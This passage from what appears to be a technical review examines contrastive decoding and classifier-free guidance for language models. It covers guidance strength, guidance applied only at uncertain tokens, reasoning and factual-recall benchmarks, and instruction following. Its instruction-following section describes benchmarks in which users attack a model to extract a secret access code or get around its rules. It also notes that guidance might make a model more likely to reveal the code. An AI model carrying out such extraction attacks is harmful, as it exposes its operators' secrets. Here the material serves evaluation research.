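| Rule-following | 62.3% | 62.7% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.0% (β = 0.6) |
| Attempts to steal or bypass an access code | 55.4% | 57.5% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% (β = 1) |
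| Precise formatting instructions | 66.6% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 77.2% (β = 0.9) |

The two large gains, on distractors and formatting, mostly appear by β = 0.3 and then level off. No score collapses at β = 1, unlike with LLaMA-65B. The best values of β range from 0.6 to 1, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because the 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 points for the distractor and formatting scores and ±6 points for the handwritten ones.

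After Mu and colleagues trained the same model further to follow system prompts, the strength hardly mattered. The distractor score started at 81.3% and stayed between 80.8% and 83.9% at every setting, with no trend, while the formatting score stayed between 83.4% and 85.1%. A strength chosen for the original model would have had little effect on the retrained one.

The modest gains from the mask mentioned earlier come from a sweep of α on this retrained model. The sweep is a weak test of the mask, because guidance changes so little here that the mask has little to correct.

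### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

A fixed β applies the same penalty however uncertain the model's prediction is. Yang and colleagues propose Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI), which applies guidance only when the entropy of the prediction exceeds a threshold. MTI uses γ = 1.5 (β = 0.5) for those tokens and ordinary decoding for the rest.

The software makes the negative prediction by adding "OUTPUT ERROR" to the end of the text so far and running the model to predict the next token. This reuses the stored results for the existing text, so the method needs no second cache. On five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds with ordinary decoding, 12,411 with guidance at every token and 4,551 with MTI at a threshold of 1.0.

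It makes sense to guide only uncertain tokens, because guidance rarely changes the others. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the next has 0.5%, the second token's r must be about 39,000 times the top token's to overtake it at β = 0.5. When Yang and colleagues guided every token of Qwen3-8B's answers to programming problems, the top choice changed mainly where entropy was high. But a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per answer, so even rare changes to steps that were already correct could add up.

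They tested this on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest with 30 problems, and averaged eight attempts at each. The last column gives the share of tokens that received guidance at a threshold of 1.0.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Every token guided | Uncertain tokens guided | Share guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 54.2% | 48.3% | 62.9% | 21.1% |
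| Ling-mini-2.0 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 71.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 73.3% | 75.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.3% | 75.4% | 81.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.6% | 72.9% | 82.9% | 9.0% |

Selective guidance beats both no guidance and guidance on every token on all five models, and guiding every token is worse than no guidance on four of them. The size of the gains is less reliable. At a threshold of 2.0, Ling-mini-2.0 received guidance on only 0.01% of its tokens, yet its score rose by 5 points. Chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation for that gain than so few changes.

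The direct test of whether guiding confident tokens does harm is also uncertain. With guidance only at an entropy of 1.5 or below, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 73.75% to 71.67%. That is five fewer correct attempts out of 240, though Yang and colleagues call it a significant degradation.

The MTI formula also has no plausibility mask. A mask would have blocked every change at the tokens where the model is most confident, so part of MTI's advantage over guiding every token might disappear if both versions used one. *LoopCD* (2026), which applies contrastive decoding to models that run the same layers repeatedly, adds the mask to its version of MTI.

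The largest gains came under greedy decoding, where small reasoning models often loop. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 29.3% with greedy decoding, mainly because it repeated itself, and 51.5% with MTI at a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary sampling also helps models escape loops, so greedy decoding is a weak baseline here. Meaningless negative prompts such as "apple" also improved this model's average score, though by less than "OUTPUT ERROR", which suggests that some of the benefit comes from disturbing the prediction in any way.

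Too strong a penalty can greatly reduce accuracy even when it applies to only a minority of tokens. Yang and colleagues replaced the guidance formula with the expert's log-probability minus 1.5 times the amateur's, a ranking that no positive β produces. Where the two models agree, the score is −0.5 times the log-probability, so the most likely token scores lowest. Ling-mini-2.0's AIME score fell from 60% to 3.3% when every token was scored this way, and to 1.7% when only the most uncertain 17.5% were. With a weight of 0.5, which ranks tokens as β = 1 does, the same model scored 65% when the formula applied to every token and up to 70% when it applied only to uncertain ones.

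### Setting the thresholds from recent text

A fixed entropy threshold may suit one model or kind of text better than another. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead set their threshold relative to the text the model has just written. Their method, Confidence-Driven Contrastive Decoding (CCD), measures confidence as the average of −log(probability) over the few most likely tokens. This average is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With two tokens, a 99% to 1% split gives 2.3, while an even split gives 0.7.

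CCD keeps the confidence values of recent tokens in a sliding window. If the new value is low compared with those values, CCD subtracts a negative prediction at a fixed strength. That prediction comes from a copy of the text in which a meaningless placeholder replaces the tokens the model was most confident about. The copy keeps the text's length and order but loses much of its content, so the model's prediction from it is less certain.

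Tang and colleagues chose the thresholds on the 2025 AIME and used them unchanged on three other mathematics contests, which makes theirs the clearest test of whether a setting works on contests it wasn't tuned on. Across three Qwen3 models, CCD raised scores by an average of 4.3 points on the 2025 AIME and 3.1 points on the other three contests. Scores on those three rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. In the same study, MTI with its published settings beat ordinary sampling in 10 of 12 comparisons.

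The thresholds carried over less well between models. The pair that worked best for the 4B and 14B models raised the 8B model's score on the 2025 AIME by 0.4 points, compared with 3.8 points for the 8B model's best pair. Another pair left the 8B model's score unchanged.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the contrast. CCD's negative prediction is deliberately flat, and subtracting a flat prediction has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Comparisons with ordinary sampling and MTI cannot separate the effect of the contrast from that of a lower temperature. A better control would lower the temperature at the same uncertain tokens without subtracting anything.

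Both methods use only the positive prediction. A rule could instead use the disagreement between the two predictions, as DoLa does when choosing which early layer to subtract. The basic formula already uses this disagreement to some extent. Raising β further where the predictions disagree most would be risky, since a large gap can mean that the expert has learned something the amateur has not, or that the amateur's prediction is mostly noise.

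### Whether a setting carries over to a new model

The most common recommendation is β = 0.5. O'Brien and Lewis use it as their default, and Sanchez and colleagues report results at γ = 1.5, which is the same strength, for all nine of their standard benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues varied the strength on DeepSeek-R1-7B, the average over three benchmarks also peaked at β = 0.5 and changed little at nearby values. In the system-prompt sweep, β = 0.5 would have kept between 71% and 96% of the best gain on four of the five tests, and 43% on the fifth, the handwritten requests.

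Even so, it is only a starting point. At γ = 1.5, all 15 models tested by Sanchez and colleagues did better on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) but worse on WinoGrande (identifying what an ambiguous word refers to). They warn that a strength suited to one context may be wrong for another. Newer models may need a weaker penalty. In the Temporal Guidance experiments, Qwen3-1.7B improved at β = 0.2, while Qwen3-8B barely improved at any strength.

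Several of the published gains are also somewhat inflated because researchers chose the strength using the test results. O'Brien and Lewis mention no separate data for tuning β. They report that LLaMA-65B outperforms GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, 57.7% to 57.1%, but they use β = 0.25, the best value in their sweep. At the default β = 0.5, LLaMA-65B scored 56.8%, slightly below GPT-3.5. Mu and colleagues compare guidance with other methods using the best-performing configuration for each benchmark. Yang and colleagues report results for every threshold and recommend choosing one by cross-validation on held-out data, but the best figures they highlight come from the test sets.

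For a new model or task, a developer can start with β = 0.5 and α = 0.1, then compare a few values of β on examples kept out of the final test. These values should include β = 0, since the best setting may be no penalty. The developer should score the correctness of the answers separately from their format.

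## Effects on coherence, reasoning and factual recall

Even with a sensible penalty, subtraction helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Contrastive decoding kept articles and stories on topic better than sampling did. It also helped older models solve grade-school mathematics problems, but lowered their scores on factual recall tests by about two points. There is less evidence on current models, and it is less favourable.

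### Coherence in open-ended writing

Li and colleagues scored their models' continuations of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories with three automatic measures.

Diversity measures how little a text repeats itself. It is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct. If those shares are 95%, 98% and 99%, diversity is 0.92. A text stuck in a loop scores close to zero.

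MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human writing, scores a set of texts as a whole. Coherence, the third measure, compares each continuation with its prompt. A separate model turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. This score indicates whether the text stays on topic, but not whether one sentence follows from another.

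The table gives the results for OPT-13B on Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Diversity | MAUVE | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 50) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Contrastive decoding scores higher than nucleus sampling on coherence (0.69 to 0.55), including on news (0.69 to 0.62) and stories (0.62 to 0.48). A higher coherence score is weak evidence on its own, because greedy decoding also outscores nucleus sampling by repeating itself and so staying on topic. Contrastive decoding's result is more convincing because it has the highest coherence and is almost as diverse as nucleus sampling.

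Diversity was weakest in stories, where GPT-2 XL scored 0.83 with contrastive decoding and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. With OPT-13B, the scores were 0.89 and 0.93. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the method will improve with larger expert models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Crowd workers also compared pairs of continuations. On average across the three kinds of text and two expert models, they preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

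The fluency result is fragile. Contrastive decoding won significantly more often than it tied or lost in only one of the six comparisons, and workers preferred nucleus sampling for GPT-2 XL's stories, by 49.0% to 40.4%. For coherence, contrastive decoding met the same standard in five of the six. The exception was OPT-13B on Wikipedia, the case in the table, where it won 55.6% of the time and lost 24.2%.

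### The comparison with contrastive search

Contrastive search is a different method with a confusingly similar name. It uses a single model and no amateur. At each step it takes the model's k likeliest tokens and gives each one the score

(1 − w) × probability − w × greatest similarity to any earlier token

The similarity is the cosine between the model's internal vectors for the two tokens. A token that would repeat earlier material has a vector close to an existing one, so its score drops. Contrastive search therefore penalizes repetition directly, while contrastive decoding relies on the amateur model giving repetitive tokens a high probability. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) tested the method in 16 languages and reported quality comparable to human writing in 12 of them.

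Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two methods using GPT-2 XL. They used the contrastive decoding texts that Li and colleagues had released and generated the contrastive search texts themselves, with w set to 0.6 and k to 5 or 6. Four graders read pairs of texts for 150 prompts, in random order, and chose the text in each pair that was more likely to be by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness.

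| Text | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding | MAUVE, search | MAUVE, decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% | 84.1 | 92.2 |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% | 78.0 | 91.5 |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% | 84.7 | 93.2 |

The graders preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding by about two to one, although its MAUVE scores were much lower. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences, possibly because they followed Li and colleagues in computing it on only the first 128 tokens, which would miss repetition in the second half of a text. In one of their examples, a news story about drone strikes generated by contrastive decoding, sentence after sentence begins with "The Pentagon" or "The drones would".

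The two studies also disagree about coherence, because they measure it differently. Su and Xu use the average log-probability that another model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to the continuation given the prompt. On Wikipedia, contrastive search scores better by this measure, at −1.56 against −2.19 for contrastive decoding. Li and colleagues, using the vector measure, found contrastive decoding more coherent, at 0.69 against 0.59 for contrastive search. The log-probability measure is hard to trust here, since greedy decoding gets the best score, −0.41, even though its text loops.

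The human preferences are harder to dismiss. Yixuan Su helped invent contrastive search, and there were only four graders, but the margin is large and consistent across all three kinds of text. At the least, contrastive decoding was not the best available method for GPT-2 XL, even though it beat nucleus sampling.

Both sets of human ratings are for raw text predictors released in 2019 and 2022. Sen and colleagues used GPT-2 and OPT again when they returned to open-ended writing in 2025. It is still unknown whether readers would notice any benefit in the output of a current chat model.

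### Reasoning with worked steps

O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA models on seven sets of reasoning problems, using their default settings, the 1.5B amateur model and prompts with worked examples. The table shows how many points contrastive decoding added to greedy decoding's score. These differences were calculated from the paper's scores because a few of the differences printed in the paper are slightly off.

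| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | +3.6 | +5.3 | +7.8 | +5.8 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | +4.2 | +3.7 | +3.4 | −1.3 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | −0.5 | +3.0 | +2.4 | +4.7 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | −2.0 | −2.1 | +6.0 | +3.6 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −2.7 | −1.9 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | −0.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 | +2.0 |

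Only GSM8K scores improve substantially at every model size. The losses on AQuA mean little because the 7B and 13B models score about 20% there, about the same as guessing.

Contrastive decoding had almost no effect on MATH, where the 65B model solved 10.6% of problems with greedy decoding and 10.3% with the contrastive penalty. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that subtraction can only amplify what the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it cannot help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. If so, it might help a stronger expert on the same problems.

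The commonsense results are mixed. CommonsenseQA scores fell at all four model sizes, though only slightly at 65B. O'Brien and Lewis attribute the smaller loss at 65B to the larger gap between expert and amateur. However, the 30B model lost more than the 13B model, so the loss did not shrink steadily with size.

The gains also depend on the model writing out its reasoning. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the worked steps from the GSM8K examples, contrastive decoding no longer consistently improved performance. They suggest that without the steps the problems may again be too hard for the expert, leaving little difference between the two models to amplify.

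Contrastive decoding slightly lowered accuracy on bare multiplications and subtractions with numbers of up to four digits at every model size, from 58.4% to 57.6% for the 65B model. Likewise, in the small hand-sorted sample of GSM8K errors, it made more arithmetic mistakes but left out fewer steps. These results and the reduced copying from the question suggest that the penalty helps a model set up a solution more than carry it out. The evidence for better steps is weak, though, because O'Brien and Lewis found no significant differences when they evaluated the written reasoning automatically.

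### Ranking multiple-choice answers

When O'Brien and Lewis used the contrastive score to rank multiple-choice answers, the largest gain was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-65B rose from 84.2% to 88.0% at β = 1. Of the models with published scores at the time, only GPT-4 did better. Google's PaLM 2-Large scored 86.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 85.5%.

The harder half of the ARC science questions showed an unusually large gain, with accuracy rising from 56.1% to 59.7%. The other six benchmarks hardly changed, averaging 73.2% without a penalty, 73.5% at β = 0.5 and 72.8% at β = 1. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam covering many academic subjects, fell slightly, from 63.5% to 63.2%.

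### Factual recall

Contrastive decoding did worse than greedy decoding on questions that mainly require recalling a fact. LLaMA-65B's score fell from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

TriviaQA's answer key is incomplete, so O'Brien and Lewis checked samples of 100 answers marked wrong by hand. They found that 49 were correct with greedy decoding and 46 with contrastive decoding. Extrapolating from these samples gives corrected scores of about 85.8% and 83.7%, so the drop in accuracy from contrastive decoding is almost unchanged.

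The failure on obvious answers that Chang and colleagues describe would produce this kind of loss, because when both models give the right answer a high probability, the penalty falls on that answer. The short answers to most of these questions may also contribute, since they leave few intermediate steps for the contrast to improve.

Classifier-free guidance shows a similar split. Sanchez and colleagues tested models on nine standard benchmarks at β = 0.5, with no worked examples in the prompt. Each cell shows the score without guidance, then with it.

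| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
| SciQ | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| ARC, easier half | 52.5 → 58.9 | 79.7 → 84.2 |
| ARC, harder half | 41.5 → 43.9 | 55.6 → 59.0 |
| HellaSwag | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| PIQA | 77.4 → 79.8 | 82.3 → 82.6 |
| BoolQ | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| WinoGrande | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |
| TriviaQA | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |

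The gain on LAMBADA put LLaMA-7B ahead of the 77.9% reported for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In LAMBADA, models predict the last word of a passage. The method suits this task well because the subtraction penalizes words that would be likely without the passage.

Sanchez and colleagues name WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions as exceptions to a general improvement, and say they do not know why. Their results include two other exceptions, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and TriviaQA, on which all four LLaMA models scored lower.

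Of the 15 models tested on TriviaQA, every one that answered more than 20% of the questions correctly without guidance lost accuracy with it, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. None of the weaker models lost accuracy, and several gained about a point. A plausible explanation is that when the right answer is already ranked first, reordering the candidates can only do harm, and stronger models rank it first more often.

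The same study tested guidance on HumanEval, the set of programming problems. For the 350M CodeGen model, the share of problems solved by a single attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8% at β = 0.1, then fell to 8.6% at β = 1. (The printed results for the 2B and 6B models are identical in every cell, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

Not every kind of amateur model reduces factual recall. The pruned copies that Yu and colleagues used left TriviaQA scores about the same, and DoLa raised scores on TruthfulQA, although that benchmark tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions more than whether it can retrieve a fact.

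### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

O'Brien and Lewis worked mainly with LLaMA models without instruction training, and said that larger, tuned models still needed testing. Zheng and Li's 2026 experiment comes closest to a direct retest. They found that using a 0.6B amateur model lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 1.4 points.

*Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) found a small gain on an older model, Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Using a smaller model as the amateur raised GSM8K accuracy from 27.06% to 28.43%, a difference about the size of the standard error. Stronger amateurs worked better in this setting, the opposite of what O'Brien and Lewis found.

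So the large gains on GSM8K have still been shown only for untuned models from 2023. They are still widely cited, and the August 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues cites the O'Brien and Lewis study as its evidence that contrastive decoding improves reasoning. The commonsense and recall results for a small amateur model have had even less follow-up.

Most recent work on reasoning no longer uses a separate amateur model. For example, *LoopCD* contrasts a looped model's final pass through its layers (the 32nd in one model and the 4th in another) with an earlier pass. Tang and colleagues' method, which subtracts only at uncertain tokens, improved accuracy on contest mathematics by about 3–5% with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

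They concentrate on those tokens because, among 2,880 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote to problems from the 2024 AIME, those with higher average confidence were more often correct. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the uncertain tokens cause the errors, since a hard problem could cause both the uncertainty and the errors.

A small model can still be useful for a different purpose. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found, and Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, use a contrast to cut this short. The small model reads the large model's reasoning twice, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check every step. The software then computes

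new logit = large model's logit + 5 × (brief logit − verbose logit)

This method has the same structure as DExperts, in which the difference between two small models' predictions steers a third model. Here, both predictions come from one small model, which is given two different instructions and was not trained for this purpose. Only tokens in the large model's nucleus are eligible, and the large model writes the final answer alone.

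Steering Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B shortened its reasoning by 31% across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8%, which Luo and Chen describe as unchanged. On the 2025 AIME, the reasoning shrank by 29% with no loss of accuracy, while on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond it shrank by 46% and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

Between 65% and 89% of the tokens saved came after the correct answer first appeared. Before that point, the two instructions lead to nearly the same predictions, so the subtraction changes little. Luo and Chen argue that a small model can recognize when a sentence begins another check, even in a problem it could not solve, because this is largely a matter of form. That may be why a 0.6B model helps here, although subtracting a model of that size did not improve Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

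A plain request for brevity did almost as well as the contrast on some benchmarks. It shortened Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2025 AIME by 28%, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points. But its effect depends on how well the model follows the request. It shortened the reasoning of EXAONE-4.0 and Granite-4.2 by 8% and 14%, while the contrast shortened it by 25% and 40%.

### Training on contrastively generated text

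If contrastive decoding produces better text, that text might also make better training data. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) tested this with models of about 100 million parameters. The researchers trained a model on about 100 million words, then used it to generate about 100 million tokens of new text. They trained new models on a mix of 70% original and 30% generated text, repeating each run with ten random seeds.

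The best amateur was an early checkpoint of the same model, taken after 500 training steps. Partially trained amateurs also worked well on GSM8K. The mask used the usual α of 0.1, and the score was the 2022 method's plain difference, with sampling instead of beam search.

| Measure | Original text only | With ordinary samples | With mask only | With contrastive samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 24.46 | 23.56 | 24.33 | 23.73 |
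| Grammar (BLiMP) | 71.03 | 72.09 | 71.67 | 71.72 |
| Keeping track of objects in a text | 27.82 | 28.14 | 25.47 | 30.38 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 53.18 | 53.17 | 53.03 | 53.80 |
| Word formation (WUG) | 66.90 | 64.67 | 66.67 | 70.55 |
| Average relative change, seven tests | – | +2.96% | +0.66% | +4.90% |

Contrastive samples gave the largest average improvement, but ordinary samples were better for perplexity and basic grammar. The mask alone gave almost no benefit, so the gain must come from the subtraction.

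Contrastive text has its clearest advantages over ordinary samples in tracking objects, which involves reasoning, and in word formation, which tests how a model turns adjectives into nouns. These results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that contrastive text helps most with tasks that need reasoning.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The researchers chose the early-checkpoint amateur from a dozen candidates using the same tests that they report, and they used each run's best checkpoint for each test. Contrastive decoding with an amateur 20 times smaller than the main model gave an average gain of 3.55%, no better than the 3.65% from ordinary sampling restricted to the 200 likeliest tokens. With the same restriction, the early-checkpoint amateur gave a gain of 5.69%.

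Two other projects move the contrast from generation to training. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses the difference between an expert and an amateur as a training signal, which avoids running both models for every token of an answer. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts an assistant model with the same model before its assistant training. The subtraction is meant to isolate the ability to follow instructions from the knowledge that both versions share. Other models of any size or architecture can then learn that ability from the generated text.

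## Effects on instruction following

Classifier-free guidance helps a chat model most when the model would otherwise lose track of its system prompt. It helps less when the user's message contradicts that prompt, and hardly at all once a model has been further trained to follow system prompts. The evidence comes from small models released in 2024 or earlier.

### Unusual styles in a small chat model

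Sanchez and colleagues' test of GPT4All-J provides the best evidence from human judges. The negative prompt was the model's default system prompt. They wrote 25 system prompts, although their appendix lists only 23. Most specify a style or format, such as a rap, an epic poem or a Python program. They also wrote 46 user prompts, including "Why is the sky blue?", and randomly drew 1,740 combinations from the 1,150 possible pairs, so some pairs must have come up more than once.

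For each combination, the model wrote one answer without guidance and one with it, at a γ drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 6 (β from 0 to 5). Volunteers, who didn't know which answer was which, chose which one better followed the system prompt and which one better followed the user's request. The 71 volunteers cast 611 votes in total.

At γ = 3, the guided answer received 75% of votes for following the system prompt and 52% for relevance to the user's request, so guidance had not noticeably made the answers less relevant. From γ = 4 upwards, relevance fell.

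If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received only about 100. The 95% confidence interval around 75% is then about 67% to 83%, so guidance almost certainly helped. The interval around 52% is about 42% to 62%, so a real loss of relevance is possible. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because each person cast nearly nine votes on average. The 75% is also probably a little high, because it is the best result among several strengths.

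In one of the paper's examples, also at γ = 3, guidance makes the answer less relevant. The system prompt asks for a seductive answer, and the user asks about a band called Halocene. Without guidance, the model describes the band's genre, home city and first album but ignores the requested style. With guidance, the answer is flirtatious throughout and contains almost no information about the band.

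The votes measure which answer people preferred, not how often either one followed the system prompt. Sanchez and colleagues had noticed that chat models of that generation often ignored changes to their default system prompt, so there was a lot of room for improvement. They did not compare guidance with a remedy that needs less compute, such as stating the instruction twice.

### Rules from real applications

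Mu and colleagues studied guardrails, which they define as instructions whose result a judge can mark as pass or fail, such as "Respond only in English" but not "be humorous." Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 system prompts based on ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, with an added rule to stay on task.

The 239 handwritten cases pair these prompts with user messages that either fit the rules or conflict with them. In one case, the assistant may only write sales emails, and the user wants an email asking Apple's Tim Cook for help cancelling a subscription. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email. About half of the handwritten cases also ban a list of words.

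The other 504 cases include 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either role-playing or translation, as distractors. In half of them, the examples appear as earlier turns of the conversation, and in the rest they are all in one message. GPT-4o marked the responses, and its marks agreed with the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

Mu and colleagues added three existing benchmarks, adapted to system prompts. System-Rules consists of simple games and security tasks with rules that the user tries to get around. In TensorTrust, the model guards an access code against attacks written by players of an online game. System-IFEval puts the task in the user's message and precise format requirements in the system prompt, such as a limit on words in capitals.

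The negative prompt was normally the user's message without the system prompt. For System-Rules, a second negative prompt left out only the rules. The table gives pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after further training (supervised fine-tuning, then preference training with DPO). The guidance columns show the best result from ten guidance strengths, which biases the comparison in favour of guidance.

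| Test | Original | Original, guided | Retrained | Retrained, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 51.9% | 57.7% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| Distractors | 63.3% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| System-Rules | 62.3% | 64.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| System-IFEval | 66.6% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

Guidance helped the original model most with distractors and formatting. The distracting examples appear in both contexts, so subtraction should cancel much of their influence and leave mainly the effect of the system prompt. In System-IFEval, the negative context contains the task without the format requirements, so the difference between the predictions isolates the effect of those requirements.

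For formatting, though, guidance may be unnecessary wherever the developer's instructions and the user's don't conflict. When Mu and colleagues moved the same requirements from the system prompt to the start of the user's message, the original model passed 77.9% of cases without guidance, slightly better than the best guided score. This also takes less computation, because it needs no second run of the model.

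The paper's summary is inconsistent about System-Rules. It says that guidance consistently improves the original model on all benchmarks, but also that it brings little or no improvement on System-Rules. The scores support the second statement. The baseline was 62.3%. One of the two negative prompts gave scores between 62.7% and 64.0%, while the other gave 63.0% at best and 60.7% at β = 1. The results table does not label which prompt is which. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points, so there is no clear effect in either direction. The handwritten score also did not improve consistently. It dipped at the two weakest strengths before it rose.

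The result on System-Rules is probably weak because the benchmark tests whether a model can resolve a conflict between instructions, which Mu and colleagues distinguish from finding an instruction earlier in the text. They noticed the difference in OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, which did particularly well on distractors but improved less on System-Rules and TensorTrust. Guidance shows a similar pattern. It increases the influence of the system prompt, but it can't help a model that doesn't recognize that a request breaks a rule.

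The TensorTrust gain may also combine opposite effects. The score averages three abilities: refusing access without the code, keeping the code secret, and granting access when the user gives the right code. Leaving the whole system prompt out of the negative context could make the model more likely to reveal the code, as with the secret word "submarine". The same subtraction should help the model resist attacks that demand access, because a model without the rules is more likely to comply with those attacks. These effects can't be separated because the results for each strength include only the average.

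### Long conversations and long lists of rules

The distractor cases with many turns most resemble a long conversation. The retrained model did worse on these as the number of examples grew, but not when the examples were all in a single message. Mu and colleagues do not break down the guidance results by length.

Guidance may weaken over a conversation for the same reason it may weaken over a long answer. If the assistant's earlier replies followed the system prompt, the negative run can imitate them. If the model has already drifted from its instructions, the negative run has no such examples to imitate, so guidance might still help the model recover.

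Models also have trouble following many guardrails at once. The system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected contained 5.1 guardrails on average. In their test based on an adventure game, which did not use guidance, recent models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 followed a few guardrails fairly well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number rose to 20. Removing the whole system prompt from the negative context amplifies all the guardrails together, so it would not specifically strengthen the one that the model is about to violate.

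### What training had already absorbed

Training alone beat the best guidance on all five tests. Guidance achieved 86% of training's gain on distractors, 61% on formatting, 40% on the handwritten cases, 25% on TensorTrust and 7% on System-Rules. After training, guidance added only 1.1 to 2.6 points, even at the best strength for each test, and these differences are all within the confidence intervals.

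Guidance may have had little left to add because DPO had already taught the model to favour what the instructions make more likely. Mu and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In 10,000 of them, the rejected response answered the same user but followed a different system prompt. In another 10,000, it answered the same request with looser constraints. Guidance makes nearly the same comparison during generation, between predictions with and without the instructions.

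The retrained model still failed a third of the handwritten cases, so it had room to improve. Guidance may not be able to correct these remaining failures. If the model does not connect a rule with the user's request, removing the rule hardly changes its prediction, so guidance has little difference to amplify.

It is less clear which training stage reduced the gain from guidance, because the two published sets of guidance scores cover only the original model and the model after both fine-tuning and DPO. The fine-tuning, which came first, used about 151,000 examples, many with detailed system prompts.

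Guidance can still help after general instruction tuning. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already received such tuning when guidance raised its score on distractors by 15 points. Sanchez and colleagues had also compared guidance with general instruction tuning when they suggested that the two might complement each other, so these results do not necessarily contradict them. Guidance may add very little after training aimed specifically at system prompts. Such training is the better option for a developer who can retrain the model, since guidance roughly doubles the computation for every reply. Guidance remains useful for someone who can run a model but has no suitable training data.

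### Unfamiliar tasks

The tests by Kim and colleagues fit this explanation, because subtraction helped most where training had covered the tasks least. T0-3B was trained on a different collection of tasks, and its score rose from 26.58 to 29.46 with the "opposite" instruction. That gain was about twice the largest among models trained on the same collection as the test tasks, though well below Alpaca-7B's.

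Worked examples helped Alpaca more than subtraction did. With two examples in the prompt and no subtraction, it scored 37.06, nearly six points above its best score with subtraction and no examples. When the prompt included the examples, subtraction added at most 1.7 points.

The averages also hide large changes on individual types of task. With the "opposite" instruction, OpenSNI gained 7.9 points on judging whether a question could be answered and lost 9.3 points on a group labelled "coherence resolution". The scores depend on knowing the answer as well as following the instruction.

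Most of these tests used greedy decoding. When Kim and colleagues sampled from Tk-Instruct 3B at a temperature of 0.7, using a negative context without the instruction lowered the score from 43.17 to 41.61, although the same method had helped with greedy decoding.

The loss may come from the formula's weights, which raise the effective temperature, rather than from the contrast. Where the two predictions agree, a temperature of 0.7 effectively becomes 1.0, which makes the output more random. Weights that add to one would avoid this. Many chat systems sample their replies, so developers who copy a formula tested with greedy decoding should check for this problem.

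### Following a document that contradicts the model's memory

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of opposed prompts to make a model rely on a supplied passage. The positive prompt asks for an answer based on the passage, and the negative prompt asks for one based on the model's own knowledge. The method subtracts a multiple of the log-probability under the negative prompt and applies the usual mask. The paper calls the result "helpfulness", but its tests measure only whether the model gives the passage's answer when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

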